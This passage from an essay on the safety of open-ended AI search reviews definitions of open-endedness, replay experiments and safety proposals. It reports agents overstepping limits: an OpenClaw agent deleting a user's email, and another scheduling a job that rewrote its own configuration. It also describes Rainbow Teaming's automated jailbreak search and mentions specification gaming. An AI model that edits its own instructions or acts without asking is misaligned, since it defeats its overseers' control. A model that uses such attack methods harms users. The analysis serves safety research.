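The controlled society also combines two kinds of control, one over which subjects people study and one over who learns the results. A society could let researchers follow their curiosity but restrict publication of a few dangerous findings. Similarly, a computer search could explore widely, with limits on what leaves the machine. That might reduce creativity much less than directing the search, though it wouldn't help if a dangerous artifact could do harm before anyone decided whether to release it.

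The atomic bomb depended on both open research and central control. Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939, and the Manhattan Project then built a bomb within a few years under central direction and heavy secrecy. Central control worked well once people knew roughly what they were looking for, which they had learned from the earlier open research. This fits the distinction between directed and open-ended search well. It also shows that free exploration can lead to harm even when it happens long before anyone has a weapon in mind.

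Ecoffet and colleagues had left open whether the tension could be resolved. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, AI agent software that users extend with downloadable skills. Within 60 days of its launch it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and over 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its skill registry. This shows that one project grew faster than its security, but Sheth and colleagues offer no comparison to show that a better-run project would have had to give up speed or novelty.

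### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah (2020), an AI safety researcher, gave the paper a short and fairly sympathetic review within a few months of the conference, in *AI safety research problems in the AI-GA framework*, an issue of his Alignment Newsletter. He thought the problems were reasonable to work on, but he expected the work to look very similar to what would be needed if general AI came from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward. He saw "differences in difficulty" but not in which problems need solving. One reader was inclined to agree and wondered whether any distinctive features stood out.

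The three levels of objectives support Shah, since they came from work on ordinary machine learning. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a guide from a Georgetown University think tank, makes nearly the same division for machine learning generally: the task designers want done, the proxy objective they specify, and what the system actually does. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues named two dangers of open-ended AI that reinforcement learning researchers already knew. In specification gaming, an agent scores well without doing what the designer meant. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, like the maze agent heading for red objects. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggest borrowing remedies from reinforcement learning, such as penalties for changing the surroundings too much.

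Sheth and colleagues take the opposite view and say that the challenges of open-ended AI differ qualitatively from those of AI with a bounded task. Their main reason is that a safety check goes out of date. They define the risk of an artifact A at time t as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

Here h(A) is the harm that A would cause, M_t is what the observer has learned by time t, and E is the expected value. Suppose the designer accepts a risk of up to 0.01. Artifact 10 has an estimated risk of 0.002 and passes, while artifact 500 has a risk of 0.03. The designer learns little about artifact 500 from artifact 10 passing, because the system was built to move away from its earlier results.

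This is a serious practical problem, but it isn't unique to open-ended systems. A chatbot that its maker updates every month can also pass a test in January and fail it in June. Another weakness of the formal condition is that it judges both artifacts by what the observer knows at the same time t. Taken literally, it describes a case where the later artifact already looks too risky. Sheth and colleagues describe the harder case in words, where nobody can see the danger yet. They also concede that AI systems lie on a continuum from static to fully open-ended, and that several of these risks appear in weaker form along the way, which is close to Shah's position.

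In one of their examples, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's email after the software ran short of working memory and discarded an instruction to ask before acting. The agent was pursuing a set task, so ordinary agents doing directed work could also fail like this.

The argument from indirectness holds up best against Shah's reply, though mainly as a reason to expect greater difficulty. Shah thought the main difference was uncertainty about how far people could control the result of an open-ended search, even if they knew what result they wanted. He was particularly keen on studying how environments shape the agents trained in them, and asked what an environment would need to produce risk-averse agents. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning would like to know that too, which suggests that their control is already somewhat indirect.

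Even if open-ended search only makes a familiar safety problem harder, part of the solution may have to be new. One proposal in mainstream safety research is to train a model of human preferences and use it as the objective. In directed search, the model simply replaces the old score. Novelty search has no quality score to replace, so the researcher has to decide whether to use the model to filter candidates, choose parents or do something else, and each choice changes what the search can find.

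Shah's reply doesn't address the argument from evolution, which is about whether designers should want agents to outgrow their incentives. But that argument isn't specific to open-ended search either. A robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on a flawed score might also do better if it outgrew that score, and its designers would have the same trouble telling good departures from bad ones.

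Ecoffet and colleagues write that they offer few confident recommendations because the problem is complex and relatively unstudied. In their view, the existing evidence doesn't settle whether people can productively resolve the tension between creativity and control, or whether trying to guarantee good results from interventions in complex ecologies is hopeless. Most of their concrete suggestions are for experiments and benchmarks.

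## What did the 2024 case for open-ended superhuman AI add?

Ecoffet and colleagues had treated open-ended search as one promising and worrying route to advanced AI. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further, arguing that any AI that surpasses people across the board must be open-ended. They defined open-endedness formally in terms of what an observer can learn from a system, and argued that nobody should want to build a powerful open-ended system that people can't understand or guide.

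### Why superhuman AI would have to be open-ended

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" (2024) defines artificial superhuman intelligence as a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no person can match. Besides solving problems that others have posed, people form theories, invent tools and build on one another's inventions, with no obvious end. An AI that couldn't do this would be worse than people at something important, so it wouldn't count as superhuman.

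Put this way, the argument is close to true by definition. A machine that did every existing job better than people but never discovered anything would not count as superhuman AI, though it could still be dangerous. The claim about how to reach superhuman AI is more substantive. Hughes and colleagues doubt that language models will become open-ended just by training on ever larger collections of existing text. They want researchers to combine these models with open-ended algorithms that choose what to try next and test it against evidence.

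Hughes and colleagues argue that discovery depends on experience. Books and papers mostly contain finished knowledge and seldom record clearly how anyone arrived at it. Hughes and colleagues grant that a dataset good enough to teach discovery could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. Their model is the scientific method, in which people form a hypothesis, test it, write down the result and start again from there.

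Open-endedness, by the 2024 definition, differs from Clune's idea of AI-generating algorithms. An AI-generating algorithm whose objective was to pass a Turing test could stop producing anything new once it passed, and a narrow system such as POET can be open-ended without producing general AI.

### Novelty and learnability

In the definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and an observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the observer is in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E denotes the average over random outcomes.

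A system displays novelty if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

If the observer stops learning at any point, every later artifact will eventually be followed by one that is harder for the observer to predict.

A system is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Seeing more earlier artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict. A system is open-ended for an observer if both conditions hold.

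Hughes and colleagues explain why the definition needs both novelty and learnability with the example of a television showing random static. An observer soon learns the odds of each dot being black or white and then has nothing left to learn. Strictly, static fails the novelty condition from the start, since every frame is equally hard to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary pattern of noise, each switch may be a surprise, but the earlier patterns don't help the observer predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

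Taken literally, the two inequalities still count some simple random processes as open-ended. One example is a counter that moves up or down by one on each toss of a fair coin. The best guess for any later value is the current value, and the average squared error of that guess equals the number of tosses in between. After two tosses, the error is 3 for the fifth value and 6 for the eighth, so later values are harder to predict. After four tosses, the error for the fifth value falls to 1, so more history helps. Hughes and colleagues suggest that subtracting an estimate of the error due to pure chance may help in practice, and this would rule out the counter.

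The counter also never gets better at anything. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object more generally that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring information that improves its performance. They propose a rival definition for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and receives an uncertain reward. For each level of average reward, they consider the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach it. The environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising that amount at a steady rate, so that doing better always takes more knowledge.

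With eight slot machines, three bits are enough to identify the best one, so there is a limit to what an agent can usefully learn, however long it plays. In the open-ended example, the supply of items is endless and the agent may take any finite collection. Each item has a hidden value that is negative on average, so taking items at random loses, but an agent that learns which items have positive values can keep adding them to its collection. This definition captures improvement, but so far it covers only bandit problems. It also needs a reward, which open-ended search was supposed to do without, and a reward can encourage harm as easily as anything else.

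In Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, the observer's measure of error determines what counts as interesting. For example, a research student reading another lab's papers pays attention to a method that produces better results and ignores the font. The observer has to fix the measure before seeing the system, since otherwise they could call anything open-ended by ignoring what it produced and inventing artifacts of their own. But the observer and the measure are still free choices, which gives a system's builder a lot of room to claim that it is open-ended. *ROTATE* (2025), a paper on training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, argues that its training method meets the definition.

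### AdA's one month

Most real systems eventually stop producing surprises. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA (Adaptive Agent), which learned in a simulator that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. The simulator hides part of the rules in some tasks. The world resets between attempts at a task, but the agent keeps its memory, so AdA can use an early attempt to experiment and a later one to win.

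AdA's simulator offers about 25 billion task variants, and training favours those from which the agent can still learn the most. A person who looked at AdA at successive stages of training would keep finding new skills, and the order of the tasks would help them predict the next ones. But Hughes and colleagues say the novelty starts to plateau after about a month of training, because the tasks aren't rich enough and the agent's network is too small. They therefore call AdA finitely open-ended, with that month as its time horizon.

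"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" infers AdA's plateau from its published results. The inference is plausible, since the AdA researchers had found that larger agents and more tasks both led to wider skills. The paper says an experiment could measure open-endedness by how well people predict a system, but it doesn't report one.

Learnability also depends on the observer's memory. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty. The articles stay surprising, and the earlier ones help with the later ones, until the reader's memory is full. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder. At that point a longer reading history no longer helps, and the articles stop being learnable for that reader.

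### What people can still learn from

This definition has a consequence for safety. Suppose a system designs medicines, and its designs become so strange that chemists who study the earlier ones get no better at predicting the later ones. The medicines may still be excellent, but by this definition the system is no longer open-ended for people, who have also lost the ability to check it. Builders who want open-endedness for human observers therefore have to keep the system's products understandable to people. On this view, some control is part of the goal of open-endedness, whereas Ecoffet and colleagues had mostly described control as working against that goal.

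This only follows if the builders choose people as the observer. The definition allows any observer, including an AI, and Hughes and colleagues choose people for safety. They point out that a superhuman AI with a larger memory might judge itself open-ended long after people had lost track. Choosing people also complicates their main claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, because an AI that nobody could follow might still outperform everyone. If the AI is the observer instead, open-endedness doesn't keep people informed.

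Learnability is also weaker than understanding. It requires only that predictions improve, so a chemist might learn to predict the general shape of the next molecule without knowing why it works or what else it does in the body.

People can fully understand an artifact and still be harmed by it. A system could write computer viruses, each cleverer than the last and documented well enough for a security student to learn from it. The viruses would meet both conditions, novelty and learnability, but the clear documentation would make the system more dangerous because more people could copy its work. Sheth and colleagues, who adopt the definition, say that alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability and needs a separate measure of human values. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) likewise argues that open-ended exploration expands what is possible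 without making any of it responsible.

Safety also depends on what the observer is watching for. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, notes that most definitions of open-endedness make researchers choose in advance what to measure, although open-ended systems produce novelty in directions nobody fully anticipates. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, add that a fixed evaluator often can't tell what a new concept is worth, because much of its value only appears in later uses. The same is presumably true of harm. For example, someone who measures only a household robot's walking speed and balance won't notice when it learns to open the medicine cabinet.

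A system can produce a long run of instructive surprises without having explored everything that matters. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, as open-ended in its narrow field because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. Yet other researchers found tactics that beat programs of the same type and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

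### Five areas of risk

Hughes and colleagues sort the dangers by following knowledge as it passes between AI systems and people. Their suggestions mostly point to existing research.

| Area | What could go wrong | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| AI creation and agency | A system invents something that can be used for harm, or acts on the world directly while exploring | Study of the dangers as systems leave narrow simulations; safe exploration; limits on side effects |
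| Humans understanding AI creations | Artifacts become too complex for informed oversight | Automated tools for explaining AI systems, or systems designed to explain themselves and teach people |
| Humans guiding AI creation | There may be no clear objective to correct, and the results are unpredictable by design | People in the loop; a system that can take direction and alerts them to unexpected, possibly important results |
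| Human society adapting | Institutions can't keep up, or feedback loops cause something like a stock-market flash crash | Preparation in advance, and governance that can change quickly, including after the fact |
| Emergent risks of the whole | Each part is safe, but people and AI systems together produce a new problem | Monitoring, quick coordination, and safety that improves with each failure |

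Human guidance is the hardest item to reconcile with open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. Researchers have since tried several methods for steering such systems and explaining their outputs, with mixed results.

The advice on society draws on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, it is too widespread to change easily. Open-ended AI might make this worse by producing new things faster than governments can learn about the old ones. Hughes and colleagues ask decision-makers to balance gathering information against letting bad artifacts become established, but they don't say who should decide or how long is too long to wait.

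One emergent risk is that two systems that are each open-ended alone might interact so that neither stays open-ended. Progress would stop, and with it the ability to respond to new problems. Hughes and colleagues take this risk seriously because they expect people to need a supply of new ideas to manage superhuman AI, much as societies develop norms and institutions to govern people.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" calls solutions to the safety problems of open-ended AI the minimum specification for a system that anyone would want to build. These problems also make a system less useful, so customers have reason to want them solved as much as safety researchers do. A mathematics system that nobody can guide might prove obscure theorems forever, and one that nobody can understand might prove an important theorem without anyone noticing.

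The claim is weaker for deliberate misuse. A system that designs poisons on request may suit its owner perfectly, so the market won't fix that problem. The claim is also incomplete as a specification, because it includes no thresholds or tests that a system has to pass. But it does suggest kinds of solutions, which Clune's 2019 request for precautions didn't.

Hughes and colleagues want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness together rather than pause work on open-ended systems, because the right solutions may depend on how a system works. Sheth and colleagues want people to address the risks before developing the systems further. Researchers do need systems to test safeguards on, which is a reason to build small, isolated ones but not to release large ones.

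### Learning from failures

If some failures are inevitable and nobody can predict them, no list of safeguards written in advance will be enough. Hughes and colleagues therefore call for safety that is anti-fragile, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that get stronger from shocks rather than just surviving them. Aviation is partly anti-fragile, since investigators study each crash and airlines change their procedures.

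The analogy also shows that anti-fragility needs somebody to notice the failure, survive it, work out the cause and fix it before it happens again. Organisms like Ofria's, which behaved differently under test, would make failures hard to notice. An AI failure that killed millions of people would do far more harm than its lessons could justify. Anti-fragility therefore suits frequent, small failures, and other safeguards have to keep them small.

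*AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) later extended the call to AI safety in general. It lists risks of the approach, including exposing systems to shocks without strict safety protocols and uncertainty about how highly adaptive AI might evolve if its values don't fully match people's.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), published a few months before the position paper, describes a small-scale version of the idea. Its method finds inputs that make a chatbot give harmful answers, then uses them to retrain the chatbot. Two of the researchers also co-wrote the position paper.

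The method adapts MAP-Elites to attacks instead of robots. Its grid has 100 niches, one for each combination of ten types of harm and ten styles of request. The program picks a stored attack and a niche, favouring niches where the current attack is weak, and a language model rewrites the attack to fit the niche. If the rewrite is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the chatbot answers it, and a judge model decides whether that answer is more harmful than the one the niche's current attack produced. If it is, the rewrite replaces the current attack.

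Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons because a numerical score has a maximum, and once attacks reach it, the search can't tell good ones from better ones. They also thought a score would be easier to exploit.

They ran the search against four small, openly available chatbots. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked on the two Llama models and 98% on the other two. On a sample of 100, GPT-4 agreed with human graders 81% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (83%). Versions of the search that ignored earlier attacks, or never moved an attack from one niche to another, did worse, which supports the stepping-stone idea well outside the robot mazes where it began. In a separate test on cybersecurity, an automatic checker counted every attack as a success, while a human expert judged 80% to 94% of them successful, depending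 on the model.

Samvelyan and colleagues then retrained one chatbot on 1,200 of the attacks, each paired with a polite refusal. Of 300 attacks from other runs of the search, 92% had worked before retraining and 0.3% worked afterwards. The chatbot's scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. But when they ran the search again on the retrained chatbot, 39% of the new attacks worked. This is the better guide to safety, because a real attacker would adapt too. The researchers expected more rounds of attack and retraining to help further.

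This is anti-fragile in a limited sense, since failures in the laboratory became training data that made the chatbot stronger. But people chose the categories in advance, so a new kind of harm would have no niche of its own, as Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge. Rainbow Teaming also uses a creative search to test an ordinary, fairly static chatbot, which is easier than making the creative search itself safe.

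The method could also help attackers. Samvelyan and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the search takes a lot of computing power and is poor at producing one specific harmful text. But on average about half of the attacks found against one chatbot also worked on another, so someone without the computing power to run the search could use another person's collection. Other researchers have since developed the method further, and *RainbowPlus* (2025) lists storing only one attack per niche as a limitation of the original.

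### Did scaling plateau?

Hughes and colleagues predicted that improvement from scaling alone, on passively received data, "will soon plateau" and won't be enough to reach superhuman AI. They gave no date for the plateau and no way to measure it, so the prediction is hard to check.

The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than those of 2024, but this doesn't refute the prediction of a stall, because developers did more than add text. They also trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and let them use tools and learn from the results. The gains from these changes are mixed with the gains from scale, so the overall trend can't show what passive data alone would have achieved.

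The developers' change of method is better evidence that models need to learn from experience than that they need open-endedness. Cao and Yang observe that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is easy and automatic, as in programming and mathematics. In these fields, people usually supply the goal and the test, and the system searches for whatever passes. Even systems that put a language model inside an evolutionary search, one of the routes Hughes and colleagues had recommended, have mostly relied on tests written by their designers.

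Cao and Yang agree that data is part of the problem. They say nearly all training data shows people using concepts, and hardly any shows people inventing them. For example, they doubt that any current system would come up with the concept of number from pictures of five apples and seven chairs if it had never learned mathematics. This is a thought experiment that they haven't tested.

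## Can anyone predict what an open-ended search will produce?

Nobody can predict the exact artifacts an open-ended search will produce, since a search that produced only what people expected would not produce anything new. But a designer might predict the broad kind of result, which would help them decide what safeguards to build. Ecoffet and colleagues wanted researchers to measure how well designers can do this in small systems where mistakes do little harm, before anyone runs a search that could produce general intelligence. They started with evidence from biology.

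### Replaying evolution

In 1989, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the history of life. He doubted that anything like humans would reappear, even in a million replays, and regretted that nobody could do the experiment. Biologists have since done it on a small scale, mostly with microbes. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveys 51 of these laboratory studies.

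In the best-known evolution experiment, researchers started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor in 1988 and grew them in the same glucose-poor broth. More than 65,000 generations later, all twelve grew faster than the ancestor and had larger cells. Many of the same genes had mutated, though rarely in exactly the same way. The populations did about equally well in the broth they had evolved in but differed considerably on other nutrients. This is a problem for safety testing because two runs can look alike under the conditions that shaped them and behave differently elsewhere.

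After about 31,000 generations, one population also began to feed on citrate, which none of the others did. Citrate had been in the broth from the start, but *E. coli* almost never uses it when oxygen is present. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could revive bacteria from 16 points in that population's past and replay its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. A mutation had apparently made it possible thousands of generations before anyone saw a difference.

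Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, and less so as their histories diverge. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and tongues, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. If computer searches behave the same way, forecasts should work best for short runs that start out alike. Designers want an open-ended search to run for a long time and keep accumulating differences, so its results are likely to be among the harder ones to forecast.

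### Foxes, bees and toads

An unpredictable result matters less if people can correct it afterwards. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that the products of an open-ended process can respond very well to later shaping. Interventions in whole ecosystems have often gone worse. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged the wildlife without controlling the pests they were supposed to eat.

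The fox breeders could inspect every animal and choose which ones had cubs. Nobody could do that with the bees or toads once they were loose. The foxes are therefore evidence that directed search works well on the finished products of evolution. The toads are closer to a search that is still running, or to an artifact that has escaped from one. The bees and toads are also famous disasters, so they can't show how often interventions fail. A moth that Australians imported in the 1920s cleared huge areas of invasive prickly pear, but it gets far less attention than the toads.

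### Forking a search

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a computer version of the replay experiment. A researcher runs an open-ended search for a fixed time, copies it, and lets the copies continue with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's "random" choices. Because the copies share a history up to that point, any difference between them comes from later chance events.

Suppose the search is MAP-Elites, which keeps the best design found in each niche. One copy ends with 60 filled niches and the other with 50, with 40 in common. Together they have filled 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different niches, so their overlap is 40/70, or about 0.57. An overlap of 1 would mean they had filled the same niches.

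This figure can make the search look more predictable than it is, because MAP-Elites never empties a filled niche. If the original search had filled 30 niches before the fork, both copies inherited them. After the fork, one copy filled 30 new niches and the other filled 20, with only 10 in common. The overlap among new niches is 10 out of 40 distinct niches, or 0.25, which is more useful for predicting what comes next.

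An overlap score also treats every niche alike, while a designer may care mostly about one, such as robots that run into people. If 20 copies all leave that niche empty, the chance of a copy filling it could still be almost 14%, because at that rate all 20 would miss it about 5% of the time. It would take about 300 copies, all leaving the niche empty, to be equally confident that the chance is below 1%. Forking can therefore show with fairly few copies that a search is unpredictable, but it takes many more to show that the search will almost never do a particular thing. Forking also can't count a harm if nobody defined a niche for it.

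Forking at several points could show when an outcome became likely, as it did with the frozen bacteria. Sheth and colleagues are pessimistic about such tracing because, they argue, small changes cascade through an open-ended system and researchers struggle to recreate its internal state and the feedback it received. This is a serious problem for an agent on the live internet, where websites and people change. But researchers can save the whole state of a search inside a simulator, including the random seed, much more easily than they can freeze bacteria. A search that relies on a language model run by another company would be harder to replay, since the company might change the model.

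### What repeated runs have found

Researchers in artificial life had compared repeated runs long before 2020. In *Replaying the Tape* (1998), Taylor and Hallam ran Cosmos, a simulated world, 19 times, changing only the random seed. Cosmos resembles Tierra, and its self-copying programs must collect energy to survive. On measures such as the programs' copying speed and the number of program types, each run differed significantly from roughly a third to a half of the others.

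They then compared how much each measure changed between consecutive sample points, and the differences between runs almost vanished. They inferred that all the runs behaved in the same general way, but that small differences built up into different outcomes. With only ten sample points per run, the test could have missed modest differences, but the result is plausible. If it holds, a designer could predict the pace and style of change without knowing where the search would end up.

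Taylor and Hallam also estimated that a repeat run has at most a two-thirds chance of looking like the original. The chance that eight repeats all look like it is therefore at most (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, so they recommended nine runs in total. Nine runs are enough to reveal common variation, but far too few to rule out a rare and dangerous result. Cosmos was a simple world, in which programs barely interacted and mostly evolved by getting shorter or collecting more energy.

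Wagenaar and Adami, in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), moved populations of digital organisms from one environment to another. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still affected how well they did. History mattered less when the new environment was very different from the old one and adaptation was stronger. After either kind of move, the populations quickly lost computing abilities they had evolved earlier. If this holds for other systems, a designer can't assume that a search will preserve a safe behaviour once the conditions that favoured it have gone.

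The average overlap between copies in a forking experiment can obscure distinct groups of outcomes. White and Adami, in *Bifurcation into functional niches in adaptation* (2004), studied 501 replicate populations in an environment that allowed two very different strategies. Organisms could copy themselves fast, or become complex, live longer and copy more slowly. If half the copies in a forking experiment went each way, their average overlap would describe neither group, but a designer who knew that only two outcomes were likely could prepare for both.

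Quality-diversity researchers have used "reproducibility" in a narrower sense, to mean how consistently a single solution performs. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), Flageat and Cully gave each stored solution a score of 1 minus its normalised variance. A simulated walker with a quarter of the variance of the most erratic one seen in its niche would score 0.75. The score helps identify walkers that were stored because of one lucky trial. It doesn't measure whether a second search would find the same walkers, and because it is relative, a fairly erratic walker could still score highly.

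The closest recent evidence comes from *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model repeatedly rewrites warriors, the MAP-Elites algorithm stores the best of each kind, and the warrior that does best against earlier champions becomes the round's champion. Kumar and colleagues ran the process 96 times, each time from a different human-written warrior, then tested the champions against 317 other human-written warriors.

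Later champions beat or drew with more of these unfamiliar opponents. Champions from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, although their code stayed just as varied. This convergence was weak. It appeared only when Kumar and colleagues pooled many runs, and on their fitted curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All the runs used the same language model and a score that rewarded surviving and eliminating opponents, so they had less freedom to diverge than a search without a goal would.

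Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict a warrior's performance without running it. A simple statistical model, given only a numerical summary of the code, explained about 46% of the variation in how many human-written warriors each program could beat or draw with. This is impressive for a game in which changing one instruction can reverse a result, but a safety check that left more than half of the variation unexplained would need a lot of support from other checks.

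None of these experiments tested safety. The researchers measured copying speed, fitness and victories, but did not count harmful artifacts or check whether a constraint still held in a later run. The experiments also did not quite match the forking experiment of 2020. For example, Taylor and Hallam varied the seed from the beginning, and Kumar and colleagues varied the starting program.

### Looking for levers

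A search is easier to predict if its designer can push it in a known direction. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested testing many combinations of selection pressures and environments to find settings that reliably change the broad outcome. They thought earlier work on how moral behaviour might emerge in artificial life could offer hints about the conditions that favour friendly, cooperative agents.

For a search like POET, a researcher might try three penalties for falling, three ranges of course difficulty and two strengths of preference for novelty, which makes 18 combinations. Running each with nine random seeds, to separate the effect of a setting from luck, takes 162 complete searches. At a day per search, one computer would need more than five months to test just these three settings.

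In a small-scale experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. When warriors faced only the latest champion, runs often produced cycles in which warrior A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Facing up to ten past champions reduced the number of these cycles by 77%, an effect that held across many runs. But the warriors became better all-rounders whatever the setting, so changing it reduced cycling and had little effect on how general the warriors became.

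Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed training a controller to choose the settings. The experimenter gives it an exact objective, such as a simulated world in which 80% of the creatures share food. The controller chooses the incentives, perhaps the food supply and the penalty for fighting, and the search runs with them. The experimenter measures how much sharing resulted, adjusts the controller and repeats the process until the controller can pick good incentives for objectives it wasn't trained on. Houthooft and colleagues had taken a step in this direction in 2018 by evolving the formula that agents learn from, so that agents trained on it would do well at the real task.

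The proposal assumes that the experimenter can state the ideal objective perfectly, which people usually can't. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge this and say the controller would show how far anyone can steer a search without that problem. Success would be informative, but failure could mean either that the search can't be steered or that the controller wasn't good enough. Training would also be slow, since every adjustment needs at least one more complete search. Kumar and colleagues set the number of past champions by hand, so their experiment shows that a search can have a setting that influences it, but not that a machine could learn to use that setting.

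### When a safety check goes out of date

Sheth and colleagues also put their point about outdated safety checks as a formula. With R_t(A) again standing for the risk of artifact A as estimated at time t, a check fails if there are times t < t′ < t* for which

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Here ε is the largest risk the designer will accept, so the artifact at t′ passes and the one at t* doesn't. Sheth and colleagues give a matching condition for alignment that replaces harm with a measure of how badly an artifact fits human values.

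Both conditions describe a failure without showing that it will happen. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by novelty and learnability, and their definition doesn't mention harm or human values, so meeting it doesn't make either failure inevitable.

Checking repeatedly also makes the failure easier to avoid. Someone who checks the coin-toss counter every ten tosses, for example, never faces an average squared error above 10, however long it runs. A real system might become harder to predict even one step ahead, and the definition of open-endedness allows that. But if it doesn't, frequent checks can keep the prediction error limited, which a single check at the start can't.

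How often tests are needed depends on the system. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later. A test at launch would have missed this, and so would a monthly one. The simplest fix would have been to stop the agent from editing that file, which doesn't require predicting what it would write.

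### Unpredictable and harmful are different things

Suppose an observer thinks the next artifact will be one of ten equally likely possibilities. One would do 1 unit of harm and the others none, so the expected harm is 0.1. Later, the system becomes more inventive, and the observer sees 100 equally likely possibilities, still with one harmful one. The observer's chance of guessing correctly has fallen from 10% to 1%, but the expected harm has also fallen, to 0.01. If 30 of the 100 were each that harmful, it would have risen to 0.3. The expected harm depends on how likely harmful artifacts are and how much they would hurt people. A program that writes increasingly strange melodies could therefore surprise its listeners for years at almost no risk.

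A predictable system can still be unsafe. As Kumar and colleagues' runs went on, the champion programs became somewhat more alike and better at surviving against programs they had not faced before. If the champions could run on ordinary computers, the researchers could predict with growing confidence that the programs would cause problems.

Unpredictability makes the risk estimate less trustworthy. An observer's expected harm includes only the harms the observer can imagine, and the people who released the cane toads presumably expected little. When forecasts are poor, it helps to limit what an artifact can touch, because that works even for artifacts nobody foresaw. Core War programs are written in an artificial language for an artificial machine, so they can't run anywhere else, and Kumar and colleagues call this isolation a necessary layer of safety. The isolation doesn't contain the method,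 which they suggest could also search for real software vulnerabilities or design biological viruses.

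## Does restricting novelty defeat the purpose?

Restricting an open-ended search is an obvious precaution when nobody can predict what it will produce, but it may also prevent the good unexpected results that people run such searches to find. How many of these results it prevents depends largely on what the restriction applies to. Several artificial life experiments bear on this question, though most of the researchers had no interest in safety at the time.

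### The argument from stepping stones

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who invented novelty search, argued against steering by goals in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. One example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors picked the pictures they liked from a set, and the program made mutated copies of those for the next round. Stanley once started from a picture that looked like an alien's face and ended up with a car, because the eyes had turned into wheels. Someone trying to breed a car would have rejected the face.

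Stanley and Brian Woolley later took pictures that visitors had bred and made each one the target of an ordinary evolutionary search. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on combining the two kinds of search, reports that the results were never as sophisticated as the originals. The test is a little unfair to the ordinary search, since the targets were pictures that free browsing had already reached. Still, the result fits what Lehman and Stanley call deception, where scoring progress towards a goal leads the search away from it.

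The argument extends easily to safety. Nobody can tell in advance which intermediate results a great discovery will need, and any safety rule removes some intermediate results. So any safety rule might remove one that mattered, and nobody would find out, because the discovery would never happen.

A strict ban on studying chemical weapons might have delayed chemotherapy by years. Doctors who studied people exposed to mustard gas found that it destroyed white blood cells, and in the 1940s a chemical relative of the gas became one of the first drugs for cancers of the lymph system.

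However, Stanley and Lehman were criticizing searches that breed only from whatever looks most like a target, such as a car, and so discard nearly everything in every round. A safety rule against a few dangerous results is less drastic because it leaves the rest alone and doesn't rank them. Picbreeder also depended on constant rejection, since visitors dropped every picture that bored them, but they didn't reject pictures for failing to resemble a distant target.

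The mustard gas example also supports both sides of the argument, because the doctors needed to study what the gas did to the body but didn't need anyone to release more of it.

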